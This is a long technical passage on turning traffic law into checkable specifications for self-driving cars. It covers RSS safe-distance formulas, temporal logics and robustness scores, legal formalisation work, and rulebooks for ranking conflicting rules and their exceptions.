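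Call the rear car's speed *v*₁, its reaction time *t*, its acceleration during that time *a*, and its braking rate *b*. It covers *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² before it starts to brake. By then it is travelling at *v*₁ + *at*, so it needs another (*v*₁ + *at*)²/2*b* to stop. The front car, travelling at *v*₂ and braking at a rate *B*, stops in *v*₂²/2*B*. The rear car can use up the original gap plus the front car's stopping distance, so the gap has to be at least

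*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*,

or zero if that comes out negative.

The formula compares only the positions at which the cars stop. This is enough because RSS assumes the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

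Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (about 67 mph). The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during it, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 m before braking and reaches 31 m/s, while the front car stops in 56.25 m. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 120.1 m, so the required gap is about 79 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 80.1 m, and the gap falls to about 39 m.

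Drivers in Britain learn to leave a gap of at least two seconds on faster roads, which is 60 m at this speed. A car that leaves 60 m satisfies the second version of the rule but violates the first. The rule allows that gap only on one side of a braking rate of about 4.8 m/s², so the expert who chooses the rate decides whether the learned policy is permitted to do what good drivers ordinarily do.

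The other parameters matter too, though none of these changes has as large an effect:

| Change to the first calculation | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39 m |
| Reaction time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 103 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while reacting | 71 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 90 m |

The braking rate depends on the road surface as well as the car, so an engineer can't look it up from the car alone. The formula must use a rate that the car will achieve every time. Suppose the team writes 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4. In the worst case that the formula describes, a car that keeps exactly the required 39 m could then hit the stopped vehicle ahead at about 18 m/s, or 40 mph. A police collision investigator who has measured skid marks in the rain would be a good person to ask about the rate.

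Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that the parameters trade caution against traffic flow. Assuming a higher braking rate for the front car makes surprises rarer but requires a larger gap. At the extreme, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary, which would require a gap of 135 m in the first calculation. They argue that regulators should set the values, because each value is an assumption that one driver may make about another. They also accept that the values may need to differ between robotic cars and human drivers, and between dry roads and wet or icy ones.

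Besides the safe distance, an RSS rule specifies what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may keep accelerating at up to *a* for the reaction time, but then must brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. If it is stationary, it must stay put. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the method, describes the aim as making collision avoidance a mathematical theorem for cars that comply. In the single-lane case, the theorem is that a compliant rear car never hits the front one, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*.

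A formula that only requires a gap of at least *d* at all times is stricter than this, perhaps unfairly. When the front car brakes, *v*₂ falls and *d* immediately grows. A car that was keeping exactly the required gap then violates the rule, however well it responds. A team that wants to judge the driving, and not just the situation, also needs to write the response into the specification.

There is also a legal objection to RSS. RSS interprets the duty of care, the general legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, say that the RSS rules have no legal basis because they do not derive from national law. This matters less for following distance, because the German duty to be able to stop leads to nearly the same formula. The formula in the motorway rules by Maierhofer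 and colleagues differs from the RSS formula only in leaving out the acceleration during the reaction time.

Their parameters, however, are very different. They assume that the rear car can brake at 10 m/s², close to the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt, that the front car brakes at 10.5 m/s², and that the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. At 30 m/s, the required gap is about 11 m, which a car covers in less than four-tenths of a second. An examiner would fail a candidate who followed that closely. Lawyers reviewing the rule in ordinary language could approve it without noticing how short the gap is, because the number comes from the table of parameters. They need to see the gap in metres at a few familiar speeds.

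### Adding time

A predicate describes one moment, and temporal operators combine moments. Most traffic rules need only a few of them.

| Operator | Written | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Always | `G p` | `p` holds now and at every later moment |
| Eventually | `F p` | `p` holds now or at some later moment |
| Until | `p U q` | `q` holds now or later, and `p` holds at every moment before that |
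| Once | `O p` | `p` holds now or held at some earlier moment |

A time bound limits how far into the future or past the operator applies. `G[0,3] p` requires `p` to hold for the next three seconds, and `F[0,3] p` requires it to hold at some point in those three seconds.

An "eventually" without a time limit is weaker than it sounds. If a rule says a car must eventually move back after overtaking, a car that has stayed in the outside lane for forty miles hasn't yet broken it, because it still might move back. A time limit solves the problem, but somebody has to choose it.

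"Until" causes a different problem, because `p` never has to hold if `q` is already true at the start. Rule 171 of the Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) reproduces an earlier formula for this rule. The core of that formula requires the car to be stopped until there is a safe gap that lasts until the car enters the junction. If the gap is already there when the car arrives, the car can meet this requirement without stopping, as in the rolling stops for which Tesla had to recall its cars.

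Maierhofer and colleagues avoid the problem at intersections by looking backwards from the moment when the car passes the line. With the names shortened, their formula is:

`G( passes_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light → O G[0,3]( line_ahead ∧ standstill ) )`

The symbol `∧` means "and", `¬` means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign, and no working traffic light controls the junction, it must already have stood still in front of the line for three seconds. Standing still means moving at no more than 0.1 m/s, and the car must be within a metre of the line. The legal text the paper quotes for the sign requires a stop but gives no duration, and the paper lists the three seconds as a user-defined parameter.

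### Measuring how well a trace satisfies a formula

A true-or-false verdict is the same whether a gap is 10 cm or 30 m too short. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also produce a robustness score, which is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The calculation starts with the margin of each predicate, which for "the gap is over 39 m" is the gap minus 39 m.

The operators then combine the margins. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. For `p U q`, the computer goes through each moment in the period and takes the smaller of `q`'s margin at that moment and `p`'s lowest margin before it. The largest of these values is the margin for `p U q`.

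In the trace below, the required gap stays at 39 m for simplicity, and another car moves into the lane just before the third reading.

| Time | Gap | Margin | Best margin within the next 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 m | +6 | +6 |
| 1 s | 43 m | +4 | +4 |
| 2 s | 37 m | −2 | +2 |
| 3 s | 40 m | +1 | +2 |
| 4 s | 41 m | +2 | +2 |

The formula `G (gap > 39)` requires a safe gap at every moment. Its robustness is the lowest number in the third column, −2, so the car violated the rule by 2 m. `F (gap > 39)` requires a safe gap at least once, so its robustness is the highest number in that column, +6.

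A more useful rule allows the car to recover. `G F[0,2] (gap > 39)` requires that, at every moment, the gap is safe or becomes safe within two seconds. The last column gives the score of the inner part, `F[0,2] (gap > 39)`, at each moment. At 2 seconds, the margins in the window are −2, +1 and +2, and "eventually" takes the highest. "Always" then takes the lowest number in the column, so the whole formula scores +2. With a recovery limit of one second, it would score +1. The windows for the last two readings extend past the end of the trace, so this calculation uses only the readings that exist. A team should decide how to handle such cases, because the recording can't show whether a violation just before its end was about to stop.

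In their survey of legal and logical specifications, Manas and colleagues recommend robustness for duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, where the margin matters. But the robustness score for an "always" rule reflects only the worst moment, so a car that is 2 m too close for one second gets the same score as a car that is 2 m too close for ten minutes. If a formula combines a distance with a speed, computing the score also means comparing metres with metres per second. Someone has to use their judgement about driving to choose a scaling factor, which sets how many metres of missing gap are as bad as 1 m/s over the speed limit.

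### Choosing a logic

Most work on traffic rules uses one of three logics: linear temporal logic (LTL), metric temporal logic (MTL) or STL.

| Logic | What it adds | Example | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | The order of events | The car waits until the junction is clear | A duration in seconds |
| MTL | Time limits | The car restores the gap within 3 seconds | In its usual true-or-false form, the size of a violation |
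| STL | Measured quantities and robustness | The gap stays over 39 m, and the score gives the margin | What would have happened if the other car had braked |

The last entry applies to all three logics, since each evaluates formulas on a given trace. A formula can include a prediction only if a predicate computes it, as in RSS.

Maierhofer and colleagues chose MTL for intersections because LTL cannot model a duration. If the trace has ten readings a second, an engineer can work around this by writing "for three seconds" as a condition on the next thirty readings. But the formula becomes very long, and its meaning changes without warning if somebody alters the sampling rate.

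In LTL and MTL, other software usually evaluates the predicates first and passes the logic only true or false, so the distance formula and its braking rates are in a separate file. In STL, the inequality can appear in the formula itself, where an expert has a better chance of seeing it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses STL to describe dangerous traffic situations from an international standard so that software can find them in driving logs, and it includes the RSS distance in those descriptions.

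For the distance rule, LTL is enough if the gap must always be safe. The team needs MTL if the car should have three seconds to recover after another driver cuts in. STL is worth the extra work if the team also wants to rank near misses or search for the drive that comes closest to a violation.

### Writing the formula and listing the assumptions

With the names shortened again, Maierhofer and colleagues' distance rule for motorways is:

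`G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in_starts → safe_gap )`

The formula requires the car to keep a safe gap at all times from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds. The software evaluates the formula separately for every vehicle within sensor range, including those beyond the one directly ahead, because several may stop suddenly.

The formula allows the car to keep its speed or even accelerate during those three seconds, as long as the gap is safe when they end. The rule in ordinary language requires the car to recover the distance within that time, which most people would take to mean that it should start immediately. If the experts want that, the team has to add it, perhaps as a limit on acceleration while the gap is too small.

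The final step is to write down everything the formula takes for granted. For the version of the rule with a gap of 39 m, the list would include:

- The vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses.
- The car can brake at 6 m/s² or more on every surface that the ODD allows.
- Half a second covers the whole delay, including the sensors, the computer and the brakes.
- The car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that half-second.
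- The sensors detect every vehicle ahead in the lane, and measure its distance and speed accurately.
- Three seconds is a reasonable time in which to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in.

Each entry needs a source, which might be a court decision, a brake test or a named expert. An engineer's guess is also acceptable if the list labels it as one. Several assumptions will eventually stop being true, for example when the manufacturer changes the tyres or extends the ODD to roads with snow. The team can then use the list to find which formulas to revisit.

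### How the method developed

In 1986, researchers rewrote the British Nationality Act as a computer program made of logical rules. Similar work on traffic rules increased in the 2010s, when Albert Rizaldi and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich began to formalise parts of the Vienna Convention in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). By 2016 they had used it to prove that their safe-distance check was correct.

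In 2017 Rizaldi's group formalised German overtaking rules in LTL, again with Isabelle/HOL. They took account of court decisions and lawyers' feedback, and Eric Hilgendorf, a law professor at Würzburg, was a co-author. Esterle and colleagues adopt this work's useful distinction between codification, which gives the logical structure of a rule, and concretisation, which gives each predicate a definite meaning. A proof assistant helps greatly with codification and with showing that software calculates a predicate as defined, but it cannot show that a court would accept the definition.

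Rizaldi's group, for example, defined overtaking as changing lane, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. Esterle and colleagues, who formalized traffic rules for German dual carriageways in LTL, found a 1968 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice under which passing alone counts as overtaking. The definitions give different results when a car stays in the right-hand lane and passes a slower one on its left. Under the first definition, that car has not overtaken because it never changed lane, so a ban on overtaking on the right would not apply to it.

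Esterle and colleagues used court rulings to help define some other terms. The StVO allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a court had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. The group found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. They had no suitable legal value for "dense traffic" and defined it as at least eight other vehicles within 20 m.

They also changed one duty considerably. German law tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the right as soon as possible. Rizaldi's group interpreted "as soon as possible" as the moment when the car can return with a safe distance to the vehicle behind it. Esterle and colleagues cited the many exceptions to the rule and relaxed it so that it only forbids returning before that moment. A car that never leaves the left lane therefore satisfies it. They disclose the change and write that legal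 experts still need to verify their analysis.

Formalising a rule can also expose a problem in the law itself. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but when a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane have to let vehicles from the ending lane merge one at a time. Esterle and colleagues found that the StVO does not make the second rule an exception to the first, so the two contradict each other where both apply. No choice of predicates can resolve this contradiction, and the group asked for the regulations to be clarified.

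The motorway rules that Maierhofer and colleagues published in 2020 drew on more kinds of legal source than earlier work. They cover, among other things, speed, unnecessary braking, stopping, reversing, and the emergency lane that German drivers have to form in a traffic jam. Many of the terms needed numbers. For example, a car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less, and braking is abrupt if it exceeds 2 m/s². In slow traffic, a car may pass vehicles on its left at a "slightly higher speed", which the group defined as less than 20 km/h above the speed of those vehicles.

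At intersections, the difficult word to define was "endanger". Maierhofer and colleagues, with legal support from Hilgendorf and Pia Mesenberg at Würzburg, based their definition on the StVO, a commentary and a court ruling. Under this definition, a car endangers another if it pulls in up to 15 m ahead and the other car brakes at 1 m/s² or more. A car also endangers another if it is in the area where their paths cross less than a second before the other arrives, or enters that area less than half a second after the other has left. A lawyer can say whether these are the right things to measure, but a court ruling on one collision is unlikely to settle whether half a second is enough.

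The intersection rules explicitly leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and rail vehicles, and assume that the car has an unobstructed view. A team planning a service in a city centre could reuse the treatment of traffic lights and priority signs, but it would have to write its own rules for pedestrians and cyclists, who are the most vulnerable people on the road.

Schwammberger and Alves, researchers in Germany and Brazil, formalised Rules 170 to 172 of the British Highway Code, which cover junctions. They argue that temporal logic handles words such as "before" and "until" well but has no natural way to express a "safe gap", so they extended a spatial logic. A formula in this logic describes stretches of road from the car's point of view, for example the car itself, then some free road, then a free part of the junction. They worked from the text of the Code and explained their own choices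 where the wording was open. For instance, Rule 170 tells drivers to watch out for road users without specifying where or when, so they assumed that it applies at junctions and at all times.

In *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) define a safe gap as a free stretch of road at least as long as a value that depends on the size of the car. They then turn Rules 170 and 171 into diagrams of what a driver does in what order, and those into state machines with clocks. They leave the value for the gap open because it also depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. This is reasonable for a general framework, but until someone supplies the number, nobody can use the formula to decide whether a particular car should have pulled out.

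Rule 170 also shows why a team should record the date of its legal text. The version in both papers gives priority to pedestrians who have started to cross. The Code changed in January 2022, and under the newer wording, which Schwammberger and colleagues quote, drivers should also give way to people waiting to cross. A policy could satisfy a formula based on the old text and still drive past somebody waiting at the kerb.

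Westhofen and colleagues offer the best evidence of how much of a traffic code this method can handle. They found more than 160 rules in the StVO that matter for motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the rules they left out defined terms. They formalised 62% of the 111 completely. The rest depended on fewer than 60 terms that they could define only partly or not at all, and about half of those were vague legal concepts, such as "generally" in the distance rule.

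They handled the word "generally" in a way worth copying, by writing one version of the rule to detect drives that certainly comply and another to detect drives that certainly violate it. Outside a convoy, a car certainly complies only if it keeps the full distance. Their example of the violation version applies only above 10 m/s, since the law may tolerate smaller gaps when traffic is starting to move. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s therefore gets neither verdict, and a lawyer can review the case.

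Researchers have recently tried to reduce the labour. *TR2MTL* by Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) uses language models to draft the formulas. The 2025 survey by Manas and colleagues describes a method that translates rules into structured English, then into simple true-or-false logic, and finally into "Lawmaps", diagrams of legal requirements meant for both engineers and lawyers to read. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration began work in 2021 on a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles. In the survey, Manas and colleagues still call encoding an entire traffic code arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorways or basic intersections.

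## Ranking rules that conflict and writing in exceptions

A formula can be checked against any drive, but in some situations every drive open to the car breaks a rule. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a scooter rider who fell out of a bike lane in front of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the lane on its left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. If the road had only one lane each way and the car were too close to stop, it could avoid the rider only by crossing the centre line. Hitting the rider and crossing the line both violate a specification that joins "never hit a person" and "always stay on the correct side of the road" with "and", so the specification can't be used to choose between them.

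Minimum-violation planning means choosing the drive that breaks the rules least. It needs a measure of how badly a drive breaks each rule and a statement of which rules matter more. The best choice can depend on details that a short rule leaves out. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) mentions a Tesla in Romania that swerved into the opposite lane to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road, and hit an oncoming car.

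### How a rulebook compares two drives

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule *r* gives every drive *x* a violation score *r*(*x*), which is zero if the drive complies and increases with the severity of the violation. A "drive" here includes the movements of everyone else on the road. A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a pre-order, a ranking in which one rule can outrank another, two rules can tie, or two rules can be left unranked relative to each other. If A outranks B and B outranks C, then A must outrank C.

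Drive *x* is at least as good as drive *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* scores better. Drive *x* is strictly better if it is at least as good as *y* but *y* is not at least as good as *x*.

The scores matter most when the car has to break a rule. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. For a collision with a person, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that braking lowers the score even when the car can't avoid the collision.

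In one of their examples, the car has an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority. Keeping clear of it and staying in lane come next, with neither ranked above the other, and taking a short path comes last.

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: runs up to the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
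| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| c: passes partly outside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Third |
| d: passes more widely | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

Path b is better than path a because it does worse only on length and does better on blockage, which ranks higher. Neither b nor c ranks above the other. Path b comes too close to the obstacle, and the two paths are equal on blockage, the only rule ranked above clearance. Path c leaves the lane, and it does no better than b on any rule ranked above staying in the lane.

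If b and c were tied on every rule above length, b would win because it is shorter. But they are unranked rather than tied, because the rulebook doesn't order lane keeping and clearance, so length can't decide between them. The car still has to do something, so nuTonomy's developers added priorities until every pair of rules had an order. With lane keeping above clearance, the ranking from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and with clearance above lane keeping it is c, d, b, a. When experts leave a pair of rules unranked, they let the developer choose the order, so they should do this only where they would accept either result.

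A rulebook that treats hitting a person as worse than crossing the centre line sends the car around the fallen rider and across the line if the other lane is empty. If it isn't, the experts need to write more detailed collision rules. Censi and colleagues tested one possible refinement, treating collisions that are the car's own fault as worse than those someone else causes. In their simulation, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane, when the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. With a single collision rule, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane because that path gave it more room to brake. With the fault-based ranking, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

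The second ranking puts reducing blame ahead of reducing collision speed. A company's lawyer might approve of that, but a police officer who attends crashes might not. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulations after public debate, not from engineers.

### Reducing a rulebook to one number

Thousands of simulated drives are easier to sort if each has a single score. Chang and colleagues use an "error value", in which each rule weighs 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In their four-rule example, the ban on collisions has three rules below it, so it weighs 2³, or 8. The next rule has two below it and weighs 4. The last two have none below them and weigh 1 each. A drive that has a collision and also breaks one of the bottom rules by passing too close to something on its right scores 8 + 1 = 9.

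Using powers of two as weights ensures that a rule outweighs all the rules below it combined. Here, the weights of the three lower rules add up to 6, which is less than 8. In general, the weights of *m* lower rules add up to at most 2ᵐ − 1.

But the error value doesn't depend on the size of a violation. Suppose the second rule is to stay on the correct side of the road. A car that hits the fallen rider at 30 mph without leaving its lane scores 8. A car that brakes, swerves over the centre line and touches the rider at 3 mph breaks both rules and scores 12. The error value ranks the first drive as better, even though the car has a hundred times as much kinetic energy at impact. Censi and colleagues' collision score would reverse this ranking.

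Using a single number also ranks rules that the experts left unranked. Wongpiromsarn's example is the safety of property and the safety of animals. If three minor rules come below property and none below animals, the weights are 8 and 1, though nobody has ranked property above animals. Adding a fourth minor rule below property would double property's weight to 16.

Chang and colleagues use the error value to summarise falsification tests, for which a crude score is good enough. Viswanadha et al. (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, keep a separate score for each rule and compare drives through the rulebook. This preserves the experts' ranking, but sometimes leaves no way to tell which of two failures is worse.

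### Strict priorities

The simplest rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other. Software compares two drives on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie, just as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a car approaching a broken-down vehicle, ranking collision avoidance first, then making progress, then staying in lane.

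| Drive | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane without hitting anything | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The last column shows that a single number can preserve strict priorities and still partly reflect size. It is the sum of the lane score, 4 times the progress score, and 32 times the collision score. The lane score never exceeds 3, so it cannot overturn the progress rule. The lane and weighted progress scores together never exceed 27, so they cannot overturn the collision rule.

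The first two drives go equally far over the line, so ordinary robustness would give them the same score. Halder and colleagues therefore use a measure that also grows with the length of the violation.

Strict priorities are easy to explain because an engineer can point to the rule that decided the choice. They also ensure that no gain in comfort can outweigh a collision. However, a trivial difference on a high-ranked rule makes every rule below it irrelevant. In Halder and colleagues' example, scores of 3.005 and 100 on two rules beat scores of 3.006 and 2. They therefore group violations into steps, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h counts the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as much worse.

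Somebody has to choose the steps, and that choice can reintroduce the problem with the error value. The example above has only one step for collisions, so a slight touch and a full-speed crash get the same score. Experts should at least see the steps for any rule that concerns injury.

Strict priorities are also awkward when the danger is only possible. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. The rules, from the top, are to avoid hitting a pedestrian, to stay in lane, and then to keep traffic moving and passengers comfortable, with these last two unranked. The probabilities are invented for illustration:

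- If the car keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that it hits somebody, at 15 m/s.
- If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross. The impact would be at about 13 m/s.
- If it brakes hard, it stops in time whatever they do.
- If it moves 1 m out of its lane, it also avoids any collision.

If the experts tolerate no risk of collision and no departure from the lane, the car has to make an emergency stop whenever it meets this situation, even though 98% of the time nobody would have stepped out however it drove. If they accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, it can keep its speed. If they accept no chance of a collision but allow the car to go 1 m outside the lane, it moves over. The rules are ranked the same way in all three cases, but the tolerances change what the car does, so a workshop that produces only a ranked list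 leaves much of the car's behavior undecided.

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, let rules share a rank but require every pair of rules to be comparable. Their planner first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest class of rules, then tries higher classes, and stops at the first combination that works. They also use the method to judge finished drives, and fail a drive if the software can find a better one. They acknowledge that this would fail a drive that is only slightly worse, and suggest a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

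A planner of this kind breaks rules on purpose. Halder and colleagues say that a safety operator or an automated checker should approve each manoeuvre that breaks a rule, and that without approval the car should fall back on one that at least avoids a collision.

### Weighted sums

Most planners and benchmarks use weights instead. According to Chang and colleagues, the driving benchmarks CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM all combine weighted goals, such as avoiding collisions, keeping clear of other vehicles, making progress and comfort, into one score. Weights are attractive partly because standard software can optimise a single number. They also allow sensible small trades between rules. A driver will happily move 10 cm further from the lane centre to give a cyclist another 10 cm, and ranking either rule strictly above the other doesn't describe that well.

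However, enough progress can outweigh even a crash, as in the training rewards that Knox and colleagues examined. A designer can set the whole score to zero after a collision, but that effectively gives the rule against collisions strict priority.

Halder and colleagues add that good weights vary between scenes and are easy to misread. A weight of 5 on clearance and 1 on comfort means little without the units, and few driving examiners could say how much braking, in metres per second squared, is as bad as half a metre of missing clearance.

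Weighted sums also can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three paths have violation scores for clearance and lane keeping of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). If the two weights add up to 1, the middle path always scores 6, and at least one of the other two always scores 5 or less. So no choice of weights selects the middle path, though an examiner might well prefer it. Strict priorities don't select it either, unless the experts set a tolerance, such as accepting any clearance score up to 6 and then choosing the path with the lowest lane-keeping score.

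*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats a weighted sum as a rulebook in which every rule has equal rank. This suggests that a team can reasonably use weights among rules of similar importance, where trade-offs are acceptable, and strict priorities between groups of rules where they aren't. Censi and colleagues allow this, since two rules of equal rank can be merged into a weighted sum without changing any of the rulebook's existing verdicts.

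### Exceptions that the law already makes

A priority order can rank crossing a solid line as the least bad option, but it doesn't determine whether crossing is legal. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a car stuck behind a stopped lorry, with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. A car that strictly follows the rule waits until the lorry leaves, though a police officer at the scene might well tell a human driver to go round.

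The law often provides for such cases. Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line, if necessary and safe, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. Adding "and not" to a formula's condition, as described earlier, can handle a short list like this, but the formula becomes hard to read when exceptions have their own exceptions.

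Researchers in law and computing have developed logics that fit the structure better. Deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted, so it can state that a driver may cross the line, whereas temporal logic describes only whether the car did. Defeasible logic lets a general rule give way to a more specific one. A paper in the proceedings edited by Borges and colleagues combines the two for traffic rules. In simplified form, the solid line might look like this:

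- General rule: if the line is solid, crossing it is forbidden.
- Exception: if the line is solid and a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, crossing it is permitted.
- Superiority: the exception beats the general rule.
- Defeater: if a vehicle is approaching in the other lane, the exception does not apply.

A defeater can block a conclusion but can't establish one. If the experts haven't said which of two conflicting rules is superior, neither rule's conclusion follows, so the omission shows up as a missing answer.

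*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) reports that other researchers have applied these logics to overtaking rules in Queensland, and *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) applies them to part of RSS. *Advising Autonomous Cars* keeps the rules in a separate component, which gives the driving system the rules that apply in the current situation. This design would suit a learned policy, because the component doesn't need access to the network's internals.

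The main advantage of explicit exceptions is that a lawyer can trace each one to a paragraph of law. They also improve the record after an incident. Manas and colleagues describe a system that formalises a rule and its layers of exceptions, and logs whether an exception justified a manoeuvre that broke the basic rule.

However, somebody has to think of every exception in advance, which Halder and colleagues call cumbersome and often intractable. Rule 129 lists no exception for a rider who has fallen into the road, so a team that had formalised only the Code would forbid the car to cross the line. A lawyer would have to look for an exception in the regulations behind the Code or in the general defence of necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. Permissions also provide no way to choose the better of two permitted manoeuvres.

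Manas and colleagues suggest that a rulebook's ranking already handles exceptions, because a higher rule that overrides a legal one in effect creates an exception to it. This describes the car's behaviour correctly, but the exception may be far wider than the law's. Halder and colleagues rank progress above lane keeping, which is sensible behind a broken-down vehicle. Behind a lorry moving at 20 mph, the same ranking could send the car over a solid line, which Rule 129 does not permit. It is safer to write the legal exceptions into each rule first, so that a lawful crossing has a violation score of zero, and to use priorities only for the remaining conflicts.

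### Setting priorities with experts

Chang and colleagues collected 19 rules, covering collisions, clearances, lane keeping, speed, progress and comfort. The rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways if some pairs can stay unranked, and in about 10¹⁷ ways if every rule must rank strictly above or below every other. Asking experts about one pair at a time would take 171 questions, and many would be hard to answer sensibly, such as whether the left-hand clearance matters more than the limit on sideways acceleration.

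Their solution is a hierarchical rulebook, which puts similar rules into groups and ranks the groups. If one group outranks another, every rule in it outranks every rule in the other. Within a group, the rules can have equal rank, or those that protect pedestrians and cyclists can come first. There are seven groups, here in the default order:

1. safety-critical rules, which directly affect the safety of people on the road
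2. road compliance, which means keeping to the structure of the road
3. safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother even though breaking one may cause no immediate danger
4. social interpretability, which means being predictable to others
5. precautionary measures against risks that may develop later
6. progress towards the destination
7. passenger comfort.

The last two both come below the rest. Seven groups make only 21 pairs, which a workshop can get through in an afternoon.

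The order of the rules can change with the situation. For an ambulance on an emergency call, Chang and colleagues put progress above road compliance, so it may temporarily drive against traffic. In dense traffic, such as at a busy junction, they move social interpretability up because a car that hesitates confuses people around it. If the brakes are working poorly, precautionary and safety-enhancing rules become more important because the car needs more room.

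Each variation needs a definition of when it applies. Someone has to decide how many vehicles make traffic dense, and what happens if the count repeatedly crosses the limit while the car is halfway through a junction. Groups can also be too coarse. An expert may want the ambulance to use the wrong side of the road but not the pavement. If both rules are in the same group, the team has to split it.

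Chang and colleagues also let software adjust the order. The software swaps pairs of groups and keeps the swap that most improves the match with people's choices between recorded paths. Their default order already matches about 81% of those choices. A more limited version swaps only neighbouring groups, which suits a team that mostly trusts its experts' order. Experts should approve the result of either version, since a popular choice may still be illegal.

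Concrete scenes also help experts rank rules. A facilitator could show them the fallen rider with the other lane empty, then with a car approaching 100 m away, then 30 m away, and ask each time what the self-driving car should do. Replacing the rider with a cardboard box would show whether "avoid collisions" needs to be split into several rules. The record should distinguish pairs of rules that the experts consider equal from pairs that they argued about and left open, because the developer may settle only the open ones.

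NuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They recommend starting with a basic rulebook that many places can share and refining it for each place. They proved that three changes never reverse any of the rulebook's existing strict preferences: ranking two rules that were previously unranked relative to each other, merging rules of equal rank into a suitable combined score, and adding a new rule at the bottom.

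A rule that a team discovers because someone got hurt will rarely belong at the bottom of the ranking. Adding it near the top can reverse choices the experts have already approved, so the team has to rerun the old scenes and show the experts every scene in which the car now does something different.

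## Making the specification checkable on a learned policy

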